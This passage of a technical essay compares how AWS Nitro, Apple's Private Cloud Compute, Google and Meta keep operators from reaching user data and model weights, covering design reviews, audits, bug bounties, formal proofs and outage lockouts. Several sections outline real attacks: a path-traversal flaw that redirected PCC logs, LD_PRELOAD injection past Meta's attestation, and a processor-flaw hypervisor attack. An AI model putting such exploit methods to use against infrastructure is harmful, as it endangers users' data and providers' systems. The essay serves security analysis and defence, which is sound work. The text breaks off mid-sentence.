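Two companies share a Nitro server, and each can treat the other's staff as outsiders. On PCC, the operators who are locked out work for Apple, which also writes the inference software and owns the model, so there is no tenant whose engineers could still log in. But users depend on Apple for every layer, with no second company to notice a change in the software. Apple divides some of that power among its own staff. For example, people from three teams must take part whenever it issues certificates to nodes.

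The two designs also differ in who can check them. With Nitro, the company that rents the server checks the attestation, and users of its service normally don't see it. With PCC, the user's device checks the attestation on every request and withholds the data if the check fails. Apple's attestation also covers more of the machine. It includes all the code on the node, and the published images include the startup code and the Secure Enclave's firmware, whereas a Nitro attestation document does not identify AWS's startup code. However, a Nitro customer can restrict the release of weights to an image that its own engineers wrote and understand, while an iPhone owner has to rely on strangers to inspect Apple's images.

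AWS protects whatever a customer puts in a guest, which may include weights. Apple's five requirements concern users' personal data and do not mention the model. Apple evidently wants to keep its models private. The research environment it gives outsiders runs PCC's software with demonstration models, and Dittmar and colleagues could study the production model only by sending it questions. But Apple has not publicly promised that PCC would stop Apple's own staff from copying the model.

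### Which mechanisms would also protect weights

Several of Apple's measures would protect weights as well as prompts. Others work only because prompts are brief, personal and different on every node.

| Mechanism in PCC | Would it keep weights in? |
|---|---|
| No shell, debugger or Developer Mode | Yes. An operator has no session in which to read or copy the model. |
| Code signing with a fixed trust cache | Yes, except against people who can get new software signed. |
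| Restricted Execution Mode | Yes, if the node enters it before the weights arrive. |
| Pre-specified, filtered logs | Partly. They block one way out, but replies to users also leave the node. |
| New disk keys at each restart | Partly. They destroy copies left on the node, but not the master copy elsewhere. |
| Integrity checks on model files | No. They detect changes, and a thief only needs to read the file. |
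| Deletion after each reply | No. The weights have to stay loaded for the next request. |
| Relay, blind signatures and spreading of requests | No. They hide which user sent a request. |
| The phone's check against the public log | No. The phone can withhold only its own data. |

Spreading requests over many nodes is Apple's main defense against an attacker who has physical access to a node and can defeat some of its hardware protections. Apple concedes that such an attacker might extract the data the node is processing, but this would be a small, random share of users' requests. Spreading requests doesn't protect model weights in the same way, because a thief can take them from any node that serves the model or, if Apple splits the model, take each part from whichever node is easiest to reach.

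The phone's check is limited in a different way, because it protects users' data but not the weights. If Apple signed a release but left it out of the public log, nodes approved for that release could run it, but phones would not send them any data. The weights reach a node without any phone's involvement, so rogue software could load them and send them out without ever receiving a request.

To close this gap, whoever holds the master copy of the weights would have to make the same check as the phone. A key service would release the key to the weights only to nodes whose attested software appears in the log, much as the AWS key policy releases a key only to an expected image. PCC already produces the attestations and the log that such a service would need. To steal the weights, an insider would then have to put the malicious release in the public log, where researchers could eventually examine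 it, though the weights might already have been stolen by then.

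## What NCC Group's 2023 review of Nitro examined

AWS has not published its list of administrative requests, but it let one outside firm study how they work. In late 2022, it hired NCC Group, a British cybersecurity consultancy, to review Nitro's architecture, particularly AWS's claims about the security of the administrative APIs. AWS presented the review as part of a promise to tell customers more about how it runs its services. The work continued into early 2023, and NCC Group dated version 1.0 of its report 11 April 2023 and released it on 3 May (Redford, *Public Report*, 2023).

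In *API de AWS Nitro System y declaraciones de seguridad*, the Spanish edition of the report, Redford and Kuan (2023) describe a review focused on insider threats. They considered what AWS's operators could do, then what Nitro's developers and other AWS employees could do, including those who assign roles to colleagues.

### The seven claims

AWS put forward seven claims about Nitro hosts in production. NCC Group concluded that the design fully supported all of them.

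| AWS's claim | Why NCC Group accepted it |
|---|---|
| No employee can log in to a host. | The design exposes no command line and includes no way to enable or install one. |
| No administrative API can reach customers' content on a host. | No request reads content, moves it to a place where someone could read it, or weakens its protection. |
| No employee can reach content on a server's local disks or on encrypted EBS volumes. | AWS encrypts both, and nobody can use the API to create a way in. |
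| No employee can reach encrypted data as it crosses the network. | Employees can neither obtain the keys nor turn the encryption off. |
| Every use of an administrative API requires authentication and authorization. | Each request must carry a short-lived token tied to the operator's identity and rights. |
| AWS logs every use of an administrative API. | AWS immediately records every attempt, including failed ones, and monitors the log continuously. |
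| Hosts run only tested, signed software that arrives through an authorized deployment service. No employee can put code on a host directly. | The procedures give neither an operator nor a Nitro developer a way to add unauthorized functions. |

Redford and Kuan's finding on logins goes further than Xebia's word "disabled", because they report that there is nothing to switch back on. But they do not discuss the Nitro Cards separately on this point.

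According to the review, the design does not let operators give one server its own software version or patch, so they cannot single out a customer for a weaker build. The design also has no emergency procedure for bypassing the protections, unlike Google's, which keeps offline keys for that purpose.

The claim about storage does not cover unencrypted EBS volumes, which customers can still choose. None of the claims mentions a guest's memory or an AI accelerator, although both hold decrypted weights during inference. AWS says elsewhere that nobody can read a guest's memory. NCC Group's findings support that statement for access through a login or an administrative request, but not through a flaw in the hypervisor.

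### Interviews, documents and shared screens

NCC Group spent several weeks on discussion and analysis, with planning and further review over several months. It interviewed several of Nitro's most senior engineers, including the lead engineer, about the system's origins, goals and practical limits. AWS staff also shared their screens to show the reviewers information.

The reviewers used an AWS system to read five internal documents and made no copies. The most important one detailed the controls that keep operators away from customers' content, and included threat models and a description of how the APIs work. The others covered Nitro's original security design, the certificates that EC2's internal components use to recognize one another, the contents of operators' tokens, and the pipeline that deploys Nitro's software. According to the Spanish edition, parts of the pipeline document had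 been modified, which may be a translation of "redacted". If so, the reviewers saw an incomplete description of the process behind the claim about signed software.

NCC Group examined whether Nitro's design gave AWS the means to make each claim true and keep it true. A design flaw would have been enough to reject a claim. The reviewers did no hands-on testing and did not examine the implementation of any component in depth. For the claim about logging, they learned from engineers and documents that every request produces a log entry, but did not check this by sending a request to a host and looking for the entry.

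Redford and Kuan write that they relied on what AWS's staff told them and on documents AWS supplied. They cannot attest that this information was accurate or that the implementation matches the design.

### What lay outside the review

NCC Group excluded four things:

- the services of the EC2 control plane in general;
- the Nitro Hypervisor, and the firmware and software on the Nitro Cards;
- the cards themselves;
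- the physical environment and its security controls.

These exclusions cover much of the code that keeps operators out, including the Nitro Controller's check on each administrative request. NCC Group found that the design requires this check and that hosts make it independently of earlier checks elsewhere, but it did not examine the code that performs the check. Its finding therefore does not rule out a programming error that makes a request return more data than intended.

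The control plane also handles customers' requests, such as attaching a disk or copying a volume, so an intruder who could forge such a request might not need an administrative API. NCC Group examined how operators gain authority to use the Nitro APIs, but not whether someone could misuse the other services around those APIs.

The reviewers considered the secure startup process and how the Nitro cards interact. They either excluded attacks that require physical access or left them to other work.

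### Why abuse would resemble a small hardware failure

NCC Group says AWS made a trade-off, choosing a design in which a malicious attack would have about the same impact as a small-scale hardware failure. Operators need some control over servers to maintain them, and an operator who can stop a guest for good reasons can also stop one maliciously. If the APIs cannot reveal data, the damage is limited to lost service, which cloud customers already have to plan for because machines break.

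Tokens and quotas limit how many machines an abuser could disrupt. An operator's requests carry a bearer token, a credential that works for whoever holds it. The token is valid only for the resources that AWS issued it for, and it soon expires. NCC Group judged its lifetime long enough for operators to keep working if the service that issues tokens fails, but short enough to limit misuse. Quotas cap how many resources an operator can affect in a given period.

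Suppose a thief copies a token that allows its holder to stop guests on one group of servers. The thief can shut down guests there until the token expires or the quota runs out, but servers outside the group will reject the token. The thief cannot easily raise the quota, because AWS keeps the access settings with the token service's code, and changes to either must pass the same peer review.

Redford and Kuan give no figures for the tokens' lifetime or the quotas, so outsiders cannot calculate how many servers "small-scale" means. The comparison also depends on the finding that no request reveals customers' content. If one did, the quota would do little to protect model weights, because an attacker needs only one complete copy.

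### How AWS describes the result

AWS announced the report in *AWS Nitro System gets independent affirmation of its confidential compute capabilities*, a post by Liguori, one of its senior engineers. The post lists the seven claims and says the report "validates" them. It quotes NCC Group's main conclusion, including the opening qualification, "As a matter of design", and refers readers to the report for the scope and method. It does not mention that NCC Group did no testing or that it excluded the hypervisor and the cards. Liguori also describes the protections in the hypervisor and Nitro Enclaves, so a reader could easily assume that the review covered both. A second AWS announcement, which Global Security Mag reprinted, says the report "confirms" AWS's position but includes the qualification "by design".

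Some of AWS's later material omits the qualification. In 2026, Saidi wrote that third parties like NCC Group "have independently validated our approach". That year, Wilson also told a conference that the review had "affirmed all Nitro System security claims". NCC Group assessed seven claims, and Wilson's slides contain others, including that Nitro protects confidentiality on AI accelerators.

### What a design review can establish

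A design review is a good way to check a claim that something does not exist. A customer who rents a Nitro server and finds no operator login has learned little, because AWS would not expose one to customers. A reviewer can ask the engineers how they repair a host that stops responding, who approves exceptions, and which tool they use when the usual one is down. Companies usually create emergency access on purpose, so it tends to appear in design documents and in answers to such questions. To hide a deliberate back door from NCC Group, AWS's senior engineers would have had to omit it from several documents and give consistent false answers in interviews.

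Reviewers can also judge whether the rules fit together. Barring operators from running arbitrary commands would mean little if they could install their own software on a host, so NCC Group also had to look at deployment. AWS's *Change management for the Nitro System* states that only an automated pipeline can use the key that signs Nitro software, and that the pipeline logs each use. NCC Group found that even a Nitro developer could not slip in unauthorized functions. This is the most demanding of its seven findings because it concerns the people who write the code. It also depends most on whether AWS follows its procedures in practice, which the reviewers did not test.

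NCC Group partly based that finding on incentives. It argued that AWS's employees have no reason to want customers' data, that access to it would run against AWS's business goals, and that the design reinforces this. The argument is reasonable for most customers' data but weaker for the weights of a leading AI model, which a rival company or a foreign government might pay an employee to steal. AWS would still have a strong reason to prevent the theft, but the employee might not.

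AWS also paid for the review, supplied the evidence and wrote the claims under review. Commissioned reviews commonly work this way, and NCC Group put its reputation behind the result. However, customers could not add their own questions about accelerators or the control plane.

The review's age also limits it. Redford and Kuan describe it as an assessment at one point in time that gives no assurance about later changes. AWS has since introduced attestation for whole instances and a new component that isolates guests from one another. AWS can also replace the hypervisor on running servers, so a host today is unlikely to run the same software as it did in early 2023.

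### Later reviews

Wilson's 2026 slides list only one outside review as "independent validation" for Nitro, NCC Group's from 2023. The other items are two AWS whitepapers and AWS's service terms.

NCC Group reviewed AWS again in 2025, this time examining a service that runs on top of Nitro. *Amazon Elastic Kubernetes Service Platform Architecture Security Review* (Natesan and Leadbeater, 2025) covers AWS's managed version of Kubernetes, software that runs applications across many machines. Over six weeks, the reviewers assessed eight claims about the servers that AWS operates for customers as part of this service, and confirmed them all. They again relied on interviews and documents without hands-on testing, and again could not attest "whether the implementation matches the design".

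On those servers, operators can run commands from a fixed list. Natesan and Leadbeater accepted that these commands cannot reach customers' content, because the list restricts both the commands and their arguments. But their scope excluded the code that contains and enforces the list, as well as machine accounts with access to the servers. They also took Nitro's protection of data in memory as given, so the review adds no new evidence about Nitro itself.

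Academic researchers have tested part of what NCC Group left out. In *Rain* (2025), Hertogh, Quakkelaar and colleagues used a processor flaw known since 2018 to attack the hypervisors of AWS and Google from inside a rented virtual machine. Both companies permitted the work but gave the researchers no inside information. To avoid exposing other customers, the researchers rented whole servers and attacked only their own machines. On Google's cloud, they extracted a web server's secret encryption key from a neighboring virtual machine in an average of 15 hours. On AWS, they obtained only non-sensitive host data and nothing from other guests, because the Nitro Hypervisor keeps guests' sensitive data out of its own view of memory.

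That result is good evidence for one part of the hypervisor's design because the researchers tried to break it on production hardware. Amazon sponsored part of the work, according to CyberScoop, but the published attack on Google's cloud shows that the method can succeed. The researchers tested older C5 servers. They acted as a hostile customer, so the experiment does not show what an AWS operator could do.

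Both companies also told the researchers that their monitoring had not detected the attacks. NCC Group had reported that AWS's monitoring of administrative requests worked well in internal exercises, but Hertogh and colleagues made no such requests, so their attack would not have appeared in the logs of those requests.

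## Public inspection, paid bug hunting and formal proof

NCC Group's reviewers learned about Nitro from interviews and documents, and ran none of its code. Other checks cover the software itself. Apple lets anyone with a suitable Mac run PCC node software, and pays people who find ways to break it. Google and Meta have built comparable services and hired security companies to audit the source code. For its newest servers, AWS has written a mathematical proof that one small component keeps guest virtual machines isolated from each other.

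### Running Apple's server software on a Mac

Apple's Virtual Research Environment runs a released version of the node software in a virtual machine, on a Mac with an Apple chip and at least 16 gigabytes of memory. According to Apple, software above the kernel runs exactly as it does on a node, but the kernel and startup process needed changes to run in a virtual machine. The environment also includes a virtual Secure Enclave.

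Researchers can alter the software and attach a debugger to it, which nobody can do on a production node. For example, a researcher who suspects that the inference program keeps part of a prompt could send the program a test prompt, pause it and search its memory. Apple's published source code includes the part that builds and checks attestations, and the code on users' devices that enforces the check against the public log.

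Since October 2024, Apple has offered rewards for flaws in PCC:

| What the researcher demonstrates | Maximum reward |
|---|---|
| A remote attack that runs any code with any privileges | $1,000,000 |
| A remote attack that reaches a user's request data, or sensitive information about it, outside the protected system | $250,000 |
| Access to such data from a privileged position on the network | $150,000 |
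| Running unattested code from a privileged position on the network | $100,000 |
| Accidental disclosure through a deployment or configuration mistake | $50,000 |

None of these categories mentions theft of the model, and the published prices encourage researchers to focus on users' data. A researcher who extracted the weights might still earn a reward, because Apple says it will consider any flaw with a significant impact on PCC.

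### A flaw that attestation missed

The flaw that let a researcher redirect a node's logs in the test environment earned Drinor Selmanaj $150,000, according to ThreatCluster's *Apple's Private Cloud Compute Vulnerability Exposes Sensitive Data* (2026). It was in darwin-init, the first program that a node runs after the kernel starts. This program has root rights, and it downloads and unpacks the other software packages. Cyber Security News describes the attack:

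1. Darwin-init chose how to unpack a package by looking at its first four bytes. It passed any format it did not recognize to a general-purpose routine.
2. That routine did not check the file names inside the package. A name containing "../", which means "go up one folder", could place a file elsewhere on the node's writable disk.
3. Selmanaj built a package with such names and included a valid software bundle, so that the node would finish starting up.
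4. One of the misplaced files was a configuration for the log-filtering program, which then sent its logs to an address that Selmanaj controlled.

The published list of logged details includes which app made a request and how long the reply took, but not the text of any prompt. The attack changed the behavior of an approved program without adding a new one. The node's trust cache should have blocked any new program.

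The more serious problem was that Apple's attestation did not measure files on the writable disk, so a tampered node looked the same as a clean one. MITRE describes the attacker as someone in a privileged network position, which fits a data center insider better than a stranger on the internet. An operator in that position could have changed how a node behaved without getting new software signed.

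Apple fixed the flaw in release 5E290.3, and MITRE published the record in May 2026 with a severity of 6.5 out of 10. The record lists every earlier release as affected. Apple had given outside auditors and selected researchers access to the environment before its public release, so they probably missed the flaw too. Public inspection eventually found it without access to production servers.

A Mac cannot reproduce the newer PCC nodes in Google's data centers, which use Intel processors and Nvidia GPUs. In June 2026, Apple promised to publish all binaries for these nodes and give researchers access to live ones in a research mode. It planned to release details of that program later in the year.

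### Three audits of Google's and Meta's services

Meta's Private Processing handles requests from WhatsApp users, such as summarizing unread messages, on servers that use confidential computing from AMD and Nvidia. Trail of Bits (*Meta WhatsApp Private Processing*, 2025) and NCC Group (Bakos Lang, Bottinelli and colleagues, *Security and Privacy Assessment*, 2025) audited it before launch. NCC Group also audited Google's Private AI Compute, which runs AI requests from phones on Google's own chips (Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues, *Private AI Compute in the Cloud*, 2025).

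| Audit | Effort | Findings | Fixes at the time of reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trail of Bits on Meta | 12 weeks | 28: 8 high, 4 medium, 4 low, 12 informational | 16 fixed, 4 partly fixed, 8 left open |
| NCC Group on Meta | 115 person-days | 21: 3 medium, the rest lower | 16 fixed, 1 awaiting further development, 4 accepted as risks |
| NCC Group on Google | 100 person-days | 11: 3 medium, 4 low, 4 informational | Google was working on fixes |

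These counts are a poor guide to which service is safer, because the two firms rated similar problems differently. Both found that Meta's app did not check the processor's security patch level against AMD's certificate. Trail of Bits rated this high, while NCC Group placed it below its three medium findings. Conversely, NCC Group gave a medium rating to the risk that attackers could keep using old server images with known flaws, while Trail of Bits rated a closely related finding, that approvals did not expire, as informational.

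### How an insider could have got into Meta's servers

Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes a flaw that would have let a Meta insider run malicious code inside the protected guest while the attestation still matched. (A TEE, or trusted execution environment, is the protected area that confidential computing creates.) Meta's servers loaded a file of settings after attestation had measured the software. An insider could have added LD_PRELOAD, a setting that makes Linux load extra code into a program as it starts. Meta now restricts the characters that settings may contain and rejects LD_PRELOAD.

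Attestation also did not cover the tables that describe a machine's hardware to the guest's operating system, so the host could mount a similar attack through them. A malicious hypervisor could describe a fake device with access to the guest's memory and use it to read messages or keys. Meta responded with startup code that verifies the tables.

Two other findings are particularly relevant to AI servers. NCC Group found that the hypervisor could attach extra network interfaces to a guest, through which data could have leaked. Trail of Bits found that the model servers did not verify the attestation of their GPUs. Meta fixed the network problem, and the October 2026 edition of its *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025) describes a startup check in which the server compares the GPU's signed report with expected values from Nvidia and shuts down if they differ.

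Neither company tested whether the service would keep a valuable model secret. NCC Group judged it against seven assurances that Meta had chosen, all about users and their data. The summaries came from Llama 3 8B, whose weights anyone could already download. But the flaws in settings and hardware tables would have exposed weights just as they exposed messages, because the same protected system holds both in memory.

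The audits also did not settle who can change the software. Bakos Lang and colleagues did not consider in depth an insider who could push code into Meta's build system, and they had to rely on Meta to control the signing keys. Trail of Bits rated it a high-severity problem that outsiders could not rebuild the server images from source and confirm a match. It later reported progress but no complete solution. NCC Group examined a service that summarized text, and by October 2026 Meta's description also covered calls, media and web search.

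### What NCC Group could check at Google

Access rules determine who can use Google's administrative commands for the servers behind Private AI Compute. Looser rules apply during installation and repair, and stricter rules apply while the service runs. According to Google, returning a server to the looser rules requires a fresh installation, so an operator can't use them to reach data on a running service. Anderson and colleagues judged the rules appropriate but did not examine how Google had implemented them.

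They tested one route more directly. Google's staff shared a screen and deliberately crashed the three programs that Google says are the only ones that process raw user data. None produced a memory dump. The investigation tool did show the programs' error messages, which could contain private data if a programmer had written code that put it there. Google replied that its systems automatically remove such data from messages and that it has tests to catch mistakes.

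The reviewers also looked briefly at more than 370 internal services that the system may contact, which were too many to examine in depth. Google acknowledged that a deliberately malicious program could ignore the limits on outgoing requests. Such a program could also send out weights.

Google controls Borg Prime, the central service that determines which servers are genuine. Anderson and colleagues concluded that Google had robustly limited the risk to users' data "unless Google, as a whole organization, decides" to expose it. Google publishes fingerprints of its server programs, but at the time of the review, only Google and auditors with access to its internal systems could verify whether anyone had compromised the programs. The review did not cover the AMD-based platform that isolates several of the servers.

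### A small component beneath the Nitro Hypervisor

The audits looked for mistakes in a large body of code, while AWS reduced the amount of code that has to be correct and then set out to prove it correct.

In December 2025, AWS announced the Nitro Isolation Engine, which takes control of guests' memory away from most of the Nitro Hypervisor. It became generally available in June 2026 on servers with Graviton5 processors. The engine is a small program written in Rust, a programming language that prevents many common memory errors. It sits beneath the hypervisor and controls the processor's stage-two translation tables (Mulligan 2025, *Nitro Isolation Engine*).

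Those tables separate one guest from another. When a program in a guest uses a memory address, the processor translates it in two stages. The guest's own operating system sets up the first stage. The second converts the result into a location in the server's physical memory, so whatever controls the second set of tables decides which memory each guest can use. On most servers, the hypervisor controls them. On Graviton5 servers, the hypervisor must use a small set of requests to the engine, called hypercalls, to create a guest, map memory for it or shut it down.

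According to Saidi, the rest of the hypervisor has no direct access to customers' workloads. If a valid administrative request from an AWS operator triggered a bug that made the hypervisor try to copy a guest's memory, the attempt should fail. NCC Group's 2023 review did not cover the hypervisor, but with the engine, much of that code no longer has to be free of errors for guests to stay separate.

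### What AWS proved

AWS's team used Isabelle/HOL, a proof assistant, or software that checks each step of a mathematical proof. They wrote the engine in a restricted form of Rust called μRust and described in Isabelle exactly what each part of that language does. They then specified what each operation should do and proved that the code does it, always finishes, and never makes a memory error. Unlike testing, the proof covers every input to the verified operations.

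The confidentiality proof uses an idea called noninterference. Consider two copies of a server, s₁ and s₂, that differ only in the private data of one guest. In one copy, the guest holds a model's real weights, and in the other it holds random numbers. Write s₁ ≈ s₂ if an observer outside the guest cannot tell the copies apart. In simplified form, the theorem states that for every verified operation:

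if s₁ ≈ s₂, then step(s₁) ≈ step(s₂)

If the copies look the same before an operation, they also look the same after it, so an observer can repeat the operations indefinitely without learning anything about the weights. The theorem makes an exception for information that the guest has permission to release, since a guest that could reveal nothing would be useless. A separate integrity theorem states that operations on one guest do not change the private data of another.

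The models and proofs totaled about 260,000 lines in December 2025 and about 330,000 by the time Chong, Dockins and colleagues described them at a 2026 conference.

### Where the proof stops

Saidi writes that the proof assumes, among other things, that the hardware and the Rust compiler work correctly. If the compiler mistranslates a line, the program on the server may differ from the one that AWS proved correct. The proof also cannot rule out processor flaws that make the hardware itself leak data, such as the one that Hertogh and colleagues exploited on older servers.

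The proof also covers only part of the engine. According to Chong and colleagues, it covers power management, the main requests for managing guests, and some of the code that handles failed memory accesses, but not yet the management of PCI devices. PCI is the standard connection between a processor and devices such as GPUs, which can often read and write main memory directly. On an AI server, the code that assigns a GPU to the right guest is therefore as important as the code that separates the guests' memory.

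Judging by its published list of Graviton5 machines, AWS does not yet offer the engine on GPU servers. InfoQ's *AWS Graviton5 Reaches General Availability with 192 Cores* describes two general-purpose types and mentions plans for versions with more computing power or memory, but none with GPUs. AWS's proof therefore does not protect the weights of large models, which run on accelerators.

AWS calls Nitro the first formally verified cloud hypervisor, but its proofs cover only part of the hypervisor, and not the Nitro Cards or the control plane. The proved properties also do not restrict what a guest's own software sends out.

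Saidi says AWS plans to make the engine's source code and proofs available to third parties for review. Reviewers could then use Isabelle to recheck the proofs automatically and concentrate on whether the specification describes the protection customers expect. They would still need evidence that AWS's servers run the same code, which Nitro's attestation document does not provide.

### Which faults each method can reveal

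| Method | Faults it can reveal | Faults it is likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Design review, as for Nitro in 2023 | A planned emergency login, or an administrative request that returns data | Programming errors and departures from the design |
| Public inspection, as for PCC | Flaws in any released program, including ones that appear only when it runs | Hardware faults, problems on the production network, and flaws that no volunteer looks for |
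| Private audit, as for Google and Meta | Errors in source code and unsafe settings, including in software the public never sees | Anything out of scope, and changes made after the audit |
| Formal proof, as for the Nitro Isolation Engine | Any departure from the specification in the verified operations | Mistakes in the specification, the compiler, the hardware or unverified code |

With every method, someone still has to confirm that production servers run the software that was checked. Apple and Meta leave this to the attestation check on the user's device. But Selmanaj's attack on PCC and the two attacks on Meta's servers left the attestation unchanged, because each used an unmeasured input. Similarly, NCC Group found it unclear whether Google's public record covered all the settings files that affect security.

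A key service that releases the key to model weights to any server with the right measurements would have the same weakness. If an insider used LD_PRELOAD to add code to an approved image, the service would receive the expected measurements and release the key. The added code would run inside the guest, where the Nitro Isolation Engine is not designed to intervene. To prevent this, the company that builds the image must ensure that the measurements cover every file and setting that can change what the server does, or that the server treats any unmeasured ones as hostile.

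## Emergencies on servers without a shell

A shell is most useful when a server fails in a way that nobody planned for, so a company that removes it needs another way to handle such failures. AWS says that, in rare cases, a Nitro host develops a subtle fault that operators cannot debug in place. At the customer's request, AWS then works with them to reproduce the fault on separate Nitro hardware reserved for debugging. AWS concedes that this is less convenient and says it must therefore test to a higher standard before each release.

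AWS does not publish how often this happens or how long such repairs take. AWS also needs the customer's help. An AI company would have to decide whether to run its real model on the debugging hardware, where AWS's engineers can presumably look inside, or try to trigger the fault with a model that is not secret. Other companies have published more about what happens when staff cannot reach their systems, mostly after outages.

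### Zero Touch Prod

Access also causes outages. Two Google engineers, Czapiński and Wolafka (2019), in *Zero Touch Prod*, gave the example of someone who means to shut down a service in a cluster with no users, mistypes the cluster's name, and takes down one that is serving the public. They used a simple calculation to show how the risk grows with the number of people who have access. If each of n engineers has a probability p of making a mistake that leads to a major outage, then

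probability of at least one major outage = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each engineer has a 0.1% chance of causing a major outage, a team of 14 has a 1.4% chance of causing one. A company with 100 such teams, or 1,400 engineers, has a chance of more than 75%. The 0.1% is an illustration, and the calculation assumes that mistakes are independent, but the risk grows with the number of engineers, which is why a large company might restrict even those it trusts completely.

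Google adopted a rule that every change in production must be made by automation, checked in advance by software, or made by a person through an audited break-glass mechanism. To estimate the rule's value, Google set criteria for which outages it might affect, applied them to a sample of post-mortems (written reviews of outages), and extrapolated. It estimated that the rule could have prevented about 13% of the outages in scope or made them less severe. The slides do not give the number of outages in scope, and the speakers were recommending the program to others. The estimate also leaves out any outages that the new controls might have prolonged.

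Czapiński and Wolafka planned for the controls themselves to fail. Google's command proxies depend on an approval service and other systems. If the approval service is down, an engineer can ask to act alone with a written justification, which should alert security staff. If another dependency is down, the team that runs the proxy can switch it to an emergency mode, for example one that stores audit logs locally. If the proxy itself is down, engineers can request temporary membership in the groups that have direct access. These fallbacks give up, in order, the second person's approval, the central log, and the restricted list of commands. Google also suggested counting how often staff used emergency procedures when there was no emergency.

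Three years later, Beekley (2022) explained in *How Google SREs Modify Production Resources Securely & Safely* that automation still could not handle every case, especially during an incident, so Google kept routes for manual changes. ("SRE" stands for site reliability engineer, Google's name for the staff who keep services running.) By 2024, Google required anyone requesting access to a sufficiently sensitive service to cite an ongoing production emergency. For its most security-critical services, such requests had become so rare that a security team reviewed each one afterwards. A few teams that work on low-level infrastructure could still use a shell for the most complex faults, with a colleague's approval.

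Google therefore kept the shell for the kind of fault that AWS handles with its debugging hardware. Neither company has published enough to show which approach fixes such faults faster.

### Outages in which staff could not get in

On October 4, 2021, Facebook's engineers had the authority to repair their systems but could not reach them. According to Facebook (2021), a command meant to measure spare capacity on the network between its data centers disconnected them all. Facebook had a tool for blocking dangerous commands, much like the advance checks in Google's rule, but a bug let this one through. The failure also made Facebook's DNS servers, which translate names into network addresses, unreachable, and many internal repair tools stopped working without them.

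The out-of-band network, a separate connection for emergencies, was also down. Facebook sent engineers to the data centers, but its own security slowed them down by making the buildings hard to enter and the routers hard to modify, even in person. ZDNet's *Facebook's giant outage* cites a New York Times report that engineers' access cards had stopped working. The outage lasted almost six hours, according to ThousandEyes, a company that monitors internet services. Facebook still considered better everyday security worth a slower recovery from a rare event. It credited its ability to restart without further failures to regular drills in which it deliberately takes a service or a whole region offline.

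*API, ChatGPT & Sora Facing Issues* (OpenAI, 2024) describes a similar outage on December 11, 2024. A new monitoring service made thousands of servers send resource-intensive requests to the control plane of OpenAI's Kubernetes clusters. Engineers identified the cause within minutes, but they needed the control plane to remove the service, and it was too overloaded to respond. They simultaneously reduced the size of the clusters, blocked some requests and added capacity. The first cluster recovered 80 minutes after they found the cause, and the last one about three hours later. OpenAI blamed the slow repair on "the locked out effect" and promised a break-glass route to the control plane.

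Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for many websites, had two outages in late 2025. On November 18, its network failed to deliver traffic for about two hours and ten minutes, and on December 5, it failed to serve 28% of its customers' applications for about 25 minutes. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) traces each outage to a configuration change that the company sent to data centers in hundreds of cities at once. In both cases, its security systems then kept staff from the tools they needed. Cloudflare protects its internal tools with its own products, so an outage in those products can lock out the people who repair them. Some customers could not log in to change their own settings either, because the login page used a Cloudflare bot check that was also down.

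Before these outages, only a handful of Cloudflare's staff could use its break-glass routes, which gave access to few tools. Cloudflare says that by the spring of 2026 it had built backup ways to authorize staff for 18 key services and had practiced using them in a drill with more than 200 people. It had also begun to roll out most configuration changes gradually, with automatic reversal if something goes wrong.

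All three companies were locked out because the route staff used to reach the systems depended on what had failed. None of them blamed a missing shell. The danger is greater on a server without a shell, because the administrative API is the only way in, and staff lose it if the network that carries its requests or the service that authorizes them fails. Sending someone to the building also helps less, because they can't log in by plugging a keyboard into the server. A no-operator-access design therefore needs an administrative path that doesn't depend on the services staff use it to repair. Nitro's separate management network is one such measure.

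An outage may only require repairs to systems that hold no secrets. Facebook had to repair its network, for example, and a company could keep emergency access to its routers without allowing it on the servers that hold decrypted weights. OpenAI's case is harder because someone who controls Kubernetes can often start new software on the servers it manages, so emergency access to the control plane could become a route to the weights. Cloudflare's remedy also adds risk for a company in this position, because attackers would have reason to steal the account of anyone who can use an emergency route.

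### Finding a fault without reading the data

In August and early September 2025, users complained that Anthropic's Claude models were giving worse answers. Anthropic found three separate infrastructure bugs, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025), which notes the difficulty of running the service across three hardware platforms. As The Decoder summarized the bugs, some requests went to the wrong servers, some replies contained odd characters or broken code, and the system chose lower-quality responses more often than it should have. Anthropic's public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), shows that the company had found the causes and put mitigations in place by September 12.

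Anthropic's privacy rules slowed the search for the faults because engineers could not freely examine the conversations in which they appeared. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, quotes the company's explanation that internal controls "limit how and when engineers can access user interactions", particularly those that users have not reported as feedback. Anthropic's tests also missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, and differences in symptoms between platforms caused further delay. Anthropic did not estimate how much time each cause added, so the case shows only that restricting access to data can slow diagnosis.

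These engineers had limited access to users' conversations, but the published accounts do not say that they were unable to log in to servers. A server designed to prevent operators from reading its memory would restrict that access further, with no exception for urgent investigations.

Anthropic's next incident of this kind suggests that conversations users choose to share could partly substitute for direct access. In the spring of 2026, three changes to its coding product, Claude Code, made the product seem less capable. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* states that neither internal use nor its tests reproduced the problems at first. One was a bug that repeatedly discarded the model's earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. Anthropic took over a week to find it, and two unrelated internal experiments had helped to hide it. Anthropic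 credited users who submitted feedback or posted reproducible examples. The servers that run the models were not at fault, so a shell on them would not have helped. Users who choose to send in a failing conversation give engineers evidence without exposing other users' conversations, much as AWS relies on a willing customer to reproduce a fault.

### From no route to a supervised shell

The strictest option is to have no route into a running server, even during an outage. Nitro hosts and Apple's PCC nodes work this way. Operators can still restart a machine or stop using it, and they can see the health data the designers chose in advance, which on PCC is a fixed list of logs and metrics. To fix a bug or collect a new kind of measurement, the company has to release new software.

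A slightly looser design lets an operator wipe one machine and reinstall it with a chosen version of the software. Talos Linux, Sidero Labs' operating system for Kubernetes servers, has commands for this. Command notes by swibrow include one to reboot a machine, one to wipe its stored state and one to install a named version. None of them opens a login session. Letting the operator choose the version is a risk unless the machine accepts only current, approved releases.

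Operators can also use a debug copy, a separate machine that runs the same software but holds no secrets. AWS's debugging hardware can be used this way if the customer brings no secret data to it. Other examples are Google's test machines, such as those for trying out new hardware, which keep shell access, and Apple's research environment for outsiders. A copy helps only if the fault appears on it. OpenAI had tried its monitoring service on a test cluster without trouble, because the overload occurred only in clusters above a certain size.

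A company may instead need to examine the faulty machine itself. It can then use a route that erases keys and memory before it opens. In outline, it would work like this:

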